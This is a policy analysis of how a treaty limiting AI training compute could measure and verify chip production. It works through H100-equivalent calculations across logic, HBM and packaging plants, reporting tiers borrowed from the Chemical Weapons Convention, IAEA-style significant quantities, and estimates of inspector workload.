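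The packaging yield applies to all three flows, because a failed package also wastes the logic and memory inside it. Epoch AI's formulas for the use of logic wafers and HBM include the same loss. If the yield applied only to the interposer wafers, the formula would overstate output whenever logic or memory limited production.

An imaginary country has one logic fab, one HBM plant and one packaging plant, with no stocks and no trade in parts. It makes one model of AI chip, with two dies, each the size and speed of an H100's, and eight HBM stacks of eight DRAM dies each. The package has a TPP of 31,648, or 2 H100-equivalents. The dies and stacks fit on a 2,700 mm² interposer, and about 13 of these interposers fit on a wafer.

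| Plant | Wafers a month | Parts per wafer if all work | Yield | Good parts | Enough for (packages) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 4,000 | 63 dies | 60% | 151,200 dies | 75,600 |
| HBM | 15,000 | 65 stacks | 56% | 546,000 stacks | 68,250 |
| Packaging | 6,000 | 13 packages | 95%, applied at the end | – | 78,000 |

The HBM yield combines 70% for the DRAM dies with 80% for stacking. Memory supply limits output, so the country finishes about 64,800 packages a month (68,250 × 0.95), or about 129,700 H100-equivalents.

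The next table changes only the yields. Each plant keeps the same machines and processes the same number of wafers.

| Case | Logic flow | HBM flow | Packaging flow | H100-equivalents a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 75,600 | 68,250 | 78,000 | 129,700 |
| Logic yield 50% | 63,000 | 68,250 | 78,000 | 119,700 |
| Logic yield 85% | 107,100 | 68,250 | 78,000 | 129,700 |
| HBM yield 72% | 75,600 | 87,750 | 78,000 | 143,600 |
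| Logic 85% and HBM 72% | 107,100 | 87,750 | 78,000 | 148,200 |
| Packaging yield 85% | 75,600 | 68,250 | 78,000 | 116,000 |
| HBM yield 21%, as reported for CXMT | 75,600 | 25,600 | 78,000 | 48,600 |

The declared figure varies by a factor of three, from 48,600 to 148,200, with no change that an inspector walking through the plants could see. A state could stay under a limit stated in H100-equivalents just by assuming low yields.

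Raising the logic yield from 60% to 85% does not change the declared output, because memory is the limit. The country needs 136,500 logic dies a month to match its memory, so the higher yield only raises the number of unused dies from 14,700 to 77,700 a month. Each unused die would add one H100-equivalent once the country obtained enough memory for it.

Which flow is smallest also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 99% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83% in the second, after TSMC expanded. HBM became the tighter limit during 2025, and the four companies were using 97% of it by the fourth quarter.

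### Why one plant can't report in compute units

If each plant in the imaginary country reported the computing power its own parts could support, the logic fab would report 151,200 H100-equivalents, the HBM plant 136,500 and the packaging plant 156,000. These figures add up to 443,700, more than three times what the country makes.

Wafer and packaging capacity are further out of balance in the real industry. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world produced about 2.4 million 5 nm-class wafers in 2025. If all of them had carried H100 dies at a 60% yield, fabs would have made 91 million working dies. Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or 59% of the supply, so the total was around 640,000. At 25 H100s per wafer, that is enough to package 16 million. If fab owners had stated their capacity in H100-equivalents, their combined total would have been almost six times the number of H100s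 that could be packaged.

A fab also can't know the computing power of the dies it makes, because the designer may disable some of a die's circuits later. A memory maker may not know which processor its memory stacks will be packaged with. A packaging plant knows how many dies and stacks are in each package, but not necessarily how fast the finished chip will be.

Calculating the figure country by country would understate the role of countries that export parts. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM. If it sends nearly all of that abroad for packaging, the formula gives it almost no AI output, although the rest of the world would make far fewer AI chips without that HBM. For a country that trades in parts, the formula has to use the stacks and dies that reach its packaging plants, including imports.

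### What each plant would report

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses different units for different kinds of plant. OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires the capacity of a plant that made chemical agents to be stated as the amount of each substance it could make in a year, and the capacity of a plant that filled munitions as the amount of chemical it could fill into each type of munition. To schedule the destruction of plants that made the most tightly controlled chemicals, negotiators needed a common unit and used tonnes of agent, without adjusting for toxicity. A state that had to destroy some of this capacity also had to destroy any plant that supplied it or filled munitions with its product.

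An agreement on chips could work in a similar way, with physical units from each plant.

| Plant | Flows, every quarter | Stocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic fab | Wafers started and finished on each process; good and failed dies of each design that goes beside HBM or is larger than about 300 mm² | Finished wafers and loose dies |
| HBM die fab | Wafers with more than 10 vias per mm²; good and failed dies | Unstacked dies |
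| Stacking plant | Dies received; good and failed stacks of each height | Unshipped stacks |
| Packaging plant | Interposer wafers or panels used; dies and stacks received; good and failed packages of each model | Parts and packages on site |
| Final test | Packages passed, by model and serial number, with measured speed | Finished chips |

Each plant would also state its installed capacity and the tools it has on order. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, would collect the TPP of each chip model from designers, check it against the test floor's measurements, and do the conversion itself.

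Stocks of finished and unfinished chips need their own column because they can be very large and sales figures would miss them. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was holding about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes unfinished chips that had used logic wafers but not yet any memory or packaging.

The central office would also have to adjust for differences in timing. Because plants make the parts weeks before a chip ships, Epoch AI assigns roughly 77% of the logic for a quarter's chips, and two-thirds of the memory and packaging, to the previous quarter. A single plant can't make that adjustment because it doesn't know when the other parts arrived.

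The form should include failed parts because the best way to hide working parts is to report them as failed. If the imaginary fab claimed a yield of 50% when the true figure was 60%, it could set aside 25,200 working dies a month, more than 75 times as many as the hidden training run in the earlier example needs. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a defective AI chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. Applying that rule to dies and stacks would require a plant to keep its rejects until inspectors had counted them.

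Nuclear inspectors have long worked from this kind of account. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts by measuring on site. Negotiators there also faced pressure to protect commercial secrets, and Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system. Its weaker predecessor concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Accounts from chip plants wouldn't reveal undeclared plants either, unless parts went missing.

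Competitors could work out a plant's yield from a published national total, even if the inspectorate never publishes the plant's report. If the Technical Body published the imaginary country's total of 129,700 H100-equivalents a month, an analyst who knew the chip's design, the number of HBM wafers and the usual packaging yield could calculate the HBM plant's 56% yield. Publishing a range, such as 100,000 to 200,000, would prevent that and still show other governments roughly how much computing power the country was adding.

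## Quantity tiers in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses ranges for reporting production. Phosgene, for example, is an ingredient of many plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A plant that makes it reports its yearly output as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The treaty's negotiators needed to track a few dangerous activities inside a huge civilian industry, as negotiators on chips would, so they made a plant's duties depend on how dangerous its products are and how much of them it makes.

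The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects the declarations and sends the inspectors. The rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) both host copies, titled *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

### Danger and amount

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, ordered roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance (2016).

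Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their closest precursors. These chemicals have almost no commercial use. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection (testing gas masks, for example). It must do most of its production at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Schedule 2 includes precursors with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and is one step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

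A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", has no list of chemicals. It covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals, which means almost any carbon compound with its own name and formula. According to a proposed US rule from 1999 (vLex, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*), declaring these plants is meant to identify those capable of making chemical weapons or precursors. The limit is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF chemicals), elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

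| Class | Owner declares above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Longest visit without agreed extension | Minimum notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except laboratories making under 100 g for non-protective purposes | Same | Depends on risk | – |
| Schedule 2, most toxic (marked with an asterisk) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 96 hours | 48 hours |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 96 hours | 48 hours |
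| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 96 hours | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 120 hours |
| Other plants, all organic chemicals on a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 120 hours |
| Other plants, one PSF chemical in one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 120 hours |

The declaration levels run from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, a factor of two million. According to NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, inspection levels are "generally 10 times" the declaration levels. That is true of Schedule 2, but the ratio is less than seven for Schedule 3. For ordinary organic chemicals the two levels are the same, so a site that makes more than 200 tonnes must declare and is open to inspection.

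### What counts toward a limit

A Schedule 2 plant must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next one, so stopping production for a year does not end the obligation. For Schedule 3 plants, only the previous year and the next one count, and for other chemical plants, only the previous year. Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants are due at least 60 days before the year begins, and any activity planned later must be declared at least five days before it starts. A new Schedule 1 facility requires 180 days' notice.

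Plants can also drop below the inspection level. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page lists December 14, 2026 as the deadline for American owners to file a change in inspection status for a plant that will make 200 tonnes or less of unscheduled organic chemicals this year.

Mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical generally don't have to be declared unless someone could easily recover enough of the chemical to pose a risk. The annex sets no percentage for a low concentration and leaves the guidelines to the treaty's member states.

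The annex also distinguishes three levels of facility. A *unit* is the set of equipment that makes a chemical, a *plant* is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more units, and a *plant site* is one or more plants in the same place under one operational control. The choice of level can decide whether an owner has to report. UK government (2025) guidance on Schedule 3 requires a record for every plant unless the whole site makes less than 30 tonnes. If three plants on a site expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes, each needs a record under that rule because the site's total is 40 tonnes, even though no plant reaches 30 tonnes alone.

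The 30-tonne PSF limit applies to one chemical in one plant, while the 200-tonne limit applies to the whole site. A site with six plants that each make 29 tonnes of a PSF chemical produces 174 tonnes in all, so it exceeds neither limit and is left off the list.

### Who is on the list

The latest full figures come from the OPCW (2025) report on 2024. The last column divides inspector days by inspections.

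| Class | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

The separate thresholds for declaration and inspection exempt many declared sites from inspection only under Schedule 2, where half are exempt. In the two largest classes by volume, at least 93% of declared sites are open to inspection.

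At the 2024 rate, the average Schedule 2 site would be inspected every five or six years, and the average site in the fourth class once in 32 years. Inspections ran at 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic, and have recovered only to 200. Britain supported a return to 241 a year in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

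The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk. At the first visit, inspectors assess the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in storage, the plant's capacity, and its "capability and convertibility" for making and filling toxic chemicals. For Schedule 3 and the fourth class, a computer draws sites at random, weighted for geographical balance and for what the OPCW knows about each site. If a site has plants in several classes, a visit under any of them counts as an inspection of the site and lowers its chance of another visit.

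The treaty also limits the number of these random inspections a country can receive in a year to three plus 5% of its declared sites in the two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections, and one with 340 or more can receive at most 20.

Declarations are often late or wrong. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that had reported on their 2025 activities by the March 31, 2026 deadline, compared with 76 that had met the deadline a year earlier. By March 31, 2026, 101 states had reported on 2024, including Kuwait, whose report was almost a year late. The 200 inspections in 2024 found no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance, but in 108 of them the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Errors in declarations also sent three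 inspection teams to plants that weren't subject to inspection.

The figures for trade between states are worse, with discrepancies in 567 of 807 transfers (70%) of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold. This is a warning for chip negotiators, since much of the case for declaring HBM and packaging plants depends on comparing one plant's shipments with another's receipts. Stacks and dies are easier to count than chemicals in mixtures, but the countries involved would still need to use the same form, units and cut-off date.

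### The dispute over other chemical plants

The fourth class, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), makes up 84% of declared sites and received more than two-thirds of the inspections. Governments have never agreed on how much attention it deserves. The negotiators delayed inspections of these sites until the fourth year of the treaty and left states to decide later how their own proposals would affect the selection. They also required a review of the rules at the first review conference. In 2024, member states were still consulting on "OCPF site selection performance".

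The class of discrete organic chemicals, which includes methanol and urea, covers very different plants. A urea plant makes one product in enormous continuous equipment that would be nearly useless for nerve agents. A contract manufacturer that makes pesticide ingredients in general-purpose reactors could switch to making them much more easily. Yet both may declare the same tonnage band. The exemption for sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives removes some irrelevant plants, but not the urea plant.

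Someone designing a secret weapons program might choose a contract manufacturer over a Schedule 2 site that inspectors already know, which is a good reason to keep the class that covers such manufacturers. But the list is of little help to the OPCW in finding these plants, since it contains only each site's name and address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants and the output in a few bands. Tonnage is also a poor measure of versatility, so a small, flexible plant can fall below the limit that a urea plant will always exceed.

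The definition of a discrete organic chemical also causes trouble. The OPCW added a flowchart for identifying one to its *Declarations Handbook* (2022). National authorities do much of the work of deciding who must report. Britain's deals with about 350 organisations a year to collect the information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

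### Three tiers for chip plants

An agreement on chips could sort plants into tiers by how close they are to making AI chips. The top tier would contain plants that make AI dies, HBM or AI packages. The second would contain plants that could make them with their existing equipment, and the third would contain plants that would need to be converted first.

The levels in the table are based on the hidden training run in the earlier examples, which needs 325 H100-equivalents. Before yield losses, making that many takes about 5 wafers of H100 dies, 25 wafers of HBM dies and 13 interposer wafers. A logic die counts as an AI die if it sits beside HBM or is larger than about 300 mm², unless the fab documents another use.

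| Tier | Plants | Declare above | Inspect above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making | Fabs making AI dies; plants making or stacking HBM dies; plants joining logic to HBM | 13,000 mm² of AI logic or 1,280 GB of HBM a year | 130,000 mm² or 12,800 GB a year |
| Able | Other logic fabs with non-planar transistors or a pitch product below 6,000 nm²; DRAM fabs with tools for through-silicon vias; packaging plants with chip-on-wafer tools | Capacity for 5 logic, 25 DRAM or 13 interposer wafers a year | Capacity for 50, 250 or 130 wafers a year |
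| One conversion away | 28 nm-class lines with immersion scanners; DRAM fabs that meet the US cell or density test but have no via tools | Capacity for 1,000 wafers a month | Capacity for 10,000 wafers a month |

The top tier uses the MIRI draft's limits for unmonitored clusters, which are 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory. Sixteen H100 dies have a total area of about 13,000 mm². The inspection level is ten times as high, as in Schedule 2, and equals about half of the hidden training run. A commercial fab would exceed the inspection level with its third wafer, so these levels exempt very little besides laboratories, much like the 100-gram rule in Schedule 1.

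Plants in the middle tier make no AI parts, so their levels have to be based on capacity, which the annex would define by process. A plant below the declaration level would need more than a year to make its share of the parts for the hidden run. Every commercial fab, including those that make only phone processors, is far above both levels, so the levels can't determine how often inspectors visit. The agreement would need risk criteria like those for Schedule 2. The Schedule 2 criteria of capacity and convertibility apply directly to fabs. Instead of toxicity, inspectors could look at how many wafers carry large dies that the fab hasn't explained.

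The levels in the bottom tier are round numbers with no calculation behind them. If conversion cuts a line's output by three-quarters, as in the earlier example, a 28 nm line with 1,000 wafers a month could start 250 wafers a month at 7 nm class, still far more than a hidden cluster needs. A high level is tolerable because conversion takes time and tools, and because the duty to give notice proposed earlier would apply to every line with immersion scanners, whatever its size. Ordinary packaging plants could stay off the list under the similar duty proposed for them.

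This bottom tier could easily end up like the fourth class of chemical plants, which includes most of the declared sites but few of the relevant ones. The form should be short, covering only an address, the finest pitches in production, the number of immersion scanners and a capacity band. These facts are a much better guide to what a chip line could become than tonnage is for a chemical plant, so chip negotiators would have an easier job in this respect.

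### Where chips differ from chemicals

One tonne of phosgene is equivalent to any other. The chemical has a registry number, any competent laboratory can identify it, and two sites with 15 tonnes each hold the same amount as one with 30.

Chips are harder to add up than chemicals. The H100 and the H20 probably share a die, yet their TPPs differ by a factor of almost seven. The danger also depends on how many chips someone connects. Forty-one offices with one eight-H100 server each would together have enough chips for the hidden training run, but ordinary internet links between them would make that run very slow. A chip plant's operator can't know how its chips will be used, so any threshold at the plant has to be set as if every die will run at full speed in one large cluster. That assumption is acceptable for a duty to report but would be harsh for a cap on production.

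AI chips also vary less in danger than chemicals do. V100 and H100 wafers differ only about eightfold, while the Convention's declaration levels differ by a factor of two million. Separate wafer levels for each process would add complexity for little benefit. However, because designs improve, a level in square millimeters would need regular revision.

An annual limit isn't enough, because chips accumulate. A plant that made 15 H100s a year would always stay below the declaration level, but after five years its customer would have 75. The one-tonne ceiling in Schedule 1 covers what a state holds at any time as well as what it acquires in a year, and chips need a similar rule. The simplest version would add up output over three years, the same period as in Schedule 2.

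**Mixtures.** The small AI cores in many phone processors resemble a low concentration of a scheduled chemical. The Convention's test for mixtures, which considers how easily the chemical can be recovered and its total amount, suits them well. Nobody can cut the AI cores out of phone chips and join them into an H100. Someone could wire many whole phone chips together, but the links between them would be far too slow to train a large model. A phone processor should lose its exemption if a designer adds fast chip-to-chip links to it.

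With a declaration threshold of 16 H100s a year, a state would need more than twenty small packaging plants to assemble the hidden cluster within a year without declaring any of them. It might be able to afford twenty packaging laboratories, though not twenty leading-edge fabs. Counting by plant site, as the Convention does for ordinary organic chemicals, stops an owner from avoiding declaration by dividing production among neighboring buildings, but not among plants in different cities. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, a group of buildings with 5 nm and 3 nm lines, should count as one site.

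The Convention's national totals are a better way to account for plants too small to declare. For Schedules 2 and 3, each state reports how much of every chemical it produced, imported and exported, in addition to declaring individual sites. A state in a chip agreement could likewise report all the HBM and AI logic made on its territory, including output from small plants. If it left those plants out, the HBM they used would be unaccounted for. This check works only if another country supplied the HBM, since a state that makes its own could falsify both the HBM and AI logic figures.

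A chemical plant declares each scheduled chemical separately, and most plants make few of them. A foundry may make thousands of designs for hundreds of customers, so it should report individually only on the few that might be AI dies. A foundry also can't predict all of next year's orders, so the Convention's rule for late additions suits it better than the yearly plan. A design needs a set of masks before production can start, so the foundry could easily report a new large design five days before the first wafer.

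The Convention's yearly reporting schedule would be much too slow for AI chips. If a fab finished a die in early January and the chip shipped 16 weeks later, a declaration due at the end of the following March would arrive about eleven months after the chip left. Quarterly reports would shorten that delay, but much less so if states filed late, as many do under the Convention.

The Convention's rules for spreading inspections across countries would also work badly for chips. Geographical balance and a limit per country suit the chemical industry, which is large and scattered over 80 countries, but most AI chip production is in Taiwan and South Korea. Under the Convention's formula, a country with 20 declared plants could receive at most four random inspections a year, even if it made most of the world's AI chips. A chip agreement should set the limit per plant, as the Convention does for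 Schedule 2 and 3 sites, which can each receive at most two routine visits a year. Two visits would not be enough for the few plants in the top tier, which should be treated like Schedule 1 facilities, where inspectors also monitor production with instruments that stay on site.

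## Coverage against inspection load

The limits suggested above for chip plants are based on the size of one hidden training run. Nuclear inspectors set their workload in a similar way, working backward from the amount of material a state would need for a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for material that a state would lose while making the weapon.

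The agency pairs each amount with a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs. Inspectors plan their work at each facility so that they would notice if someone took a significant quantity, either all at once or a little at a time.

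The choice of quantity therefore determines the cost of inspections. Moore (2025) estimates in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that if the agency halved its plutonium figure to 4 kg, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The US Department of Energy already uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. But the IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change to its figure becomes a political fight among its member states.

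Chips have conversion times too. Most of the times in the table are Epoch AI's estimates for commercial production, and the first row is a guess. A government in a hurry might be faster than Epoch AI's estimates.

| What a state diverts | Time until it has working chips |
| --- | --- |
| Finished chips in a warehouse | Days to weeks, for installation |
| Logic dies and HBM stacks at a packaging plant | About 8 weeks |
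| Finished logic dies at the fab | About 16 weeks |
| Capacity on a DRAM line, before wafers start | About 5 months |

By the nuclear method, inspectors would check stocks of finished chips more often than fabs, since a diverted chip is usable almost at once.

### Three candidate amounts

To copy the method, negotiators would need to choose how many H100-equivalents count as a significant quantity. The table gives three candidates. The running times assume 40% of peak speed, as before, and the power figures assume 1 kilowatt per H100, including its share of the server.

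| H100-equivalents | Origin | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Largest cluster outside monitoring in the MIRI draft | 5 years | 16 kW |
| 758 | US limit on remote access, November 2026 | 39 days | 0.8 MW |
| 10,000 | Size below which satellites may miss a data center | 3 days | 10 MW |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a limit for owners of chips, and it suits that purpose because a cluster of that size is too small to break the draft's ban on large training runs within any reasonable time. But it would be very demanding for factories, because inspectors would have to notice the loss of a single wafer.

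According to the National Law Review, exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over smaller buildings. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent the use of chips at a scale that could train or run advanced models.

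The US government had previously set a higher figure in a January 2025 rule, which let exporters send any one customer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. That is 1,700 H100-equivalents. The government never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn it. The earlier figure covers chips shipped in a year, while the lower one covers computing available at one time, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that officials now see more danger in small clusters.

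The 10,000 figure depends on what satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data center needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 m². At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In the one test they rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

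A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is too high for a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because a state could divert a cluster just under that size and finish a banned run in about three days. A better guide is 325 H100-equivalents, which would take 90 days to finish the run, and a threshold of 758 is reasonably close to that.

The sensible significant quantity depends on what is banned. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which state limits. Two of those, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that in 90 days would take 325,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 10,000 would need eight years. Miotti and colleagues also ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second, the 16-bit speed of about 10,000 H100s, so 10,000 would be a sensible significant quantity under their proposal.

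### How long an undeclared fab would need

Once negotiators have chosen an amount, they can work out how many wafers it takes:

Wafers needed = H100-equivalents ÷ (H100-equivalents per wafer × yield)

The next table applies this to an undeclared fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month, which is small for a commercial plant. It assumes modern designs, with 7 H100-equivalents per wafer at 28 nm, 14 at 16/14 nm, 36 at 7 nm and 63 at 5 nm, and that half the dies end up in working chips. It also assumes the fab can get enough memory and packaging.

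| Process | Wafers and time for 16 | Wafers and time for 758 | Wafers and time for 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 nm | 5 wafers, 3 hours | 217 wafers, 7 days | 2,860 wafers, 87 days |
| 16/14 nm | 3 wafers, 2 hours | 109 wafers, 3 days | 1,430 wafers, 43 days |
| 7 nm | 1 wafer, under 1 hour | 43 wafers, 31 hours | 560 wafers, 17 days |
| 5 nm | 1 wafer, under 1 hour | 25 wafers, 18 hours | 320 wafers, 10 days |

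These times measure only how much of the fab's output the state would have to use. Each wafer also spends months in production and packaging, so even the 5 nm fab couldn't deliver its first chips within a day. For 16 or 758 H100-equivalents, that delay matters much more than the process node.

The results change little under worse assumptions. If only a tenth of the dies worked, the 28 nm fab would still make 758 H100-equivalents in about a month. The process node starts to matter when the required output is large and the fab is tiny. A pilot line with 100 wafers a month would need 29 months to make 10,000 H100-equivalents at 28 nm, but about three months at 5 nm.

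The 1,000-wafer level proposed earlier for declaring 28 nm lines looks too high on these numbers. It would exempt a line that could make 758 H100-equivalents in little more than a week, without any conversion. To keep an exempt line below that amount for a whole year, negotiators would have to set the level at about 18 wafers a month, and every commercial fab would exceed that.

Older chips are harder to hide because they draw more power for the same computing capacity. V100s need about 3.4 times as much power per H100-equivalent as H100s do. If the rest of the data center scales in proportion, a V100 cluster reaches 10 megawatts, the level visible to satellites, at about 3,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Satellites would thus give more protection against older fabs than the table suggests, but none against a cluster of 758 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 2.6 megawatts even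 with V100s.

### What each line takes in

Nobody publishes a count of the world's fabs by process, so any estimate of the inspection load under a broader rule rests partly on assumptions. Baker found in 2023 that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, or fewer than 80 together, but that total doesn't show which processes the fabs run. The site counts in the next table are rough guesses that treat neighboring buildings as one site.

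The wafer figures for older processes are guesses, but those for the leading edge are a little better founded. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 200,000 wafers a month for 5 nm in 2025, and 133,000 for TSMC's 3 nm lines at the end of that year. Adding these and rounding up for growth gives 350,000 a month at 5 nm and below in 2026.

The table assumes that AI chips now take 20% of the wafers at 5 nm and below, up from the 11% that Epoch AI estimated for four large designers in 2024 and 2025. It also counts 5,000 AI wafers a month at 7 nm, roughly what Huawei seems to need.

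The last three columns give inspector-days a year under three levels of effort:

- **Light:** four visits a year of 10 inspector-days each, or 40 per site.
- **Standard:** one full inventory of 100 inspector-days and three short visits of 10, or 130 per site.
- **Resident:** four inspectors on site every day, or 1,460 per site.

| Declare at or below | Sites | Wafers a month (share of all at 28 nm or below) | Share carrying AI dies | Light | Standard | Resident |
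| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 nm | 12 | 350,000 (23%) | 20% | 480 | 1,560 | 17,520 |
| 7 nm | 16 | 550,000 (37%) | 14% | 640 | 2,080 | 23,360 |
| 16/14 nm | 25 | 800,000 (53%) | 9% | 1,000 | 3,250 | 36,500 |
| 28 nm | 50 | 1,500,000 (100%) | 5% | 2,000 | 6,500 | 73,000 |

The standard level is based partly on nuclear practice. According to an IAEA publication cited by Baker, a full inventory at a large facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. The agency made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and has some 700 facilities under safeguards, or about four inspections per facility a year.

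If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the broadest threshold would require about 65 inspectors at the standard inspection level. They would make 200 visits a year to the 50 sites, the same number of visits as chemical weapons inspectors made in 2024. Even if there are twice as many sites, 130 inspectors would be enough.

Moving the threshold from 5 nm to 28 nm multiplies the inspection work by about four, while replacing light visits with resident inspectors multiplies it by 36. The workload therefore depends far more on how intensively each site is inspected than on how many sites are listed. If only 8 of the 50 sites make AI dies, giving those 8 the standard treatment and each of the others one 10-day visit a year would take 1,460 inspector-days, less than giving all 12 sites on the 5 nm list the standard treatment.

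Stopping production would cost far more than the inspectors. At $17,500 a wafer, one lost day at all the fabs on the 5 nm list would cost about $200 million. Baker's estimate of inspection costs assumes that inspectors can check production without interrupting it, for instance by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. Scher and Thiergart think a system of fab inspections, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, could be ready in less than a year.

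### How often inspectors would have to visit

Inspectors also have to check whether chips are going missing from declared fabs. A fab that makes 10,000 wafers of H100-class dies a month at a 50% yield produces 315,000 H100-equivalents. If its owner could falsely report one in a thousand working dies as failed without anyone noticing, 315 H100-equivalents would go missing each month.

The losses would reach 16 H100-equivalents in a day and a half, 758 in about ten weeks, and 10,000 in two years and eight months. By the nuclear method, inspectors would have to be there constantly for the first amount, visit about five times a year for the second, and visit less than once a year for the third. If the owner could hide one die in a hundred, the losses would reach 758 in a week.

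Inspectors can reduce the hidden share instead of visiting more often. Nuclear inspectors must measure powders and liquids, which always leaves some material unaccounted for. Dies are separate objects, so inspectors can count every reject. That makes 758 a workable amount at a declared AI fab, but 16 would still require almost perfect accounts.

At a phone-chip fab, inspectors look for AI wafers among many others. Baker gives a formula for the number of items they must check at random:

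Items to check = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the chance of finding at least one violation, M is the number of illicit items and N is the total. In a 7 nm fab that makes 360,000 wafers a year, secretly making 758 H100-equivalents takes 43 wafers. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of them would have to check about 19,000 wafers, or 5% of the output. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, 1,500 wafers would be enough. A 28 nm fab is easier to check because the state needs more wafers for the same computing power. In a 28 nm fab of the same size, inspectors would have to check about 3,800 wafers for 758 H100-equivalents and 290 for 10,000.

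Taking 19,000 wafers off a production line for inspection is unrealistic. Cameras over the track that carries the wafers could image all of them instead, because the size of the dies is visible on the surface. This would miss AI chips with small dies, so inspectors would still need to take some samples.

### Any one stage or all of them together

Logic fabs are only part of the supply chain, which also includes HBM and packaging. A rule could require a declaration from any plant that performs one of these stages, or it could apply only where all three are present. The second version is attractive because nobody can make an H100 without all three, and it would leave out a country that only makes phone processors.

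The all-together version would cover almost nothing if it applied to individual plants, because the stages usually take place in different buildings. If it applied to countries, coverage would depend on where the plants happen to be. If country A makes the logic, B makes the HBM and C does the packaging, none of them would have to declare anything, although together they might supply most of the world's AI chips. China is building all three stages at home and would have to declare, so it seems very unlikely to sign.

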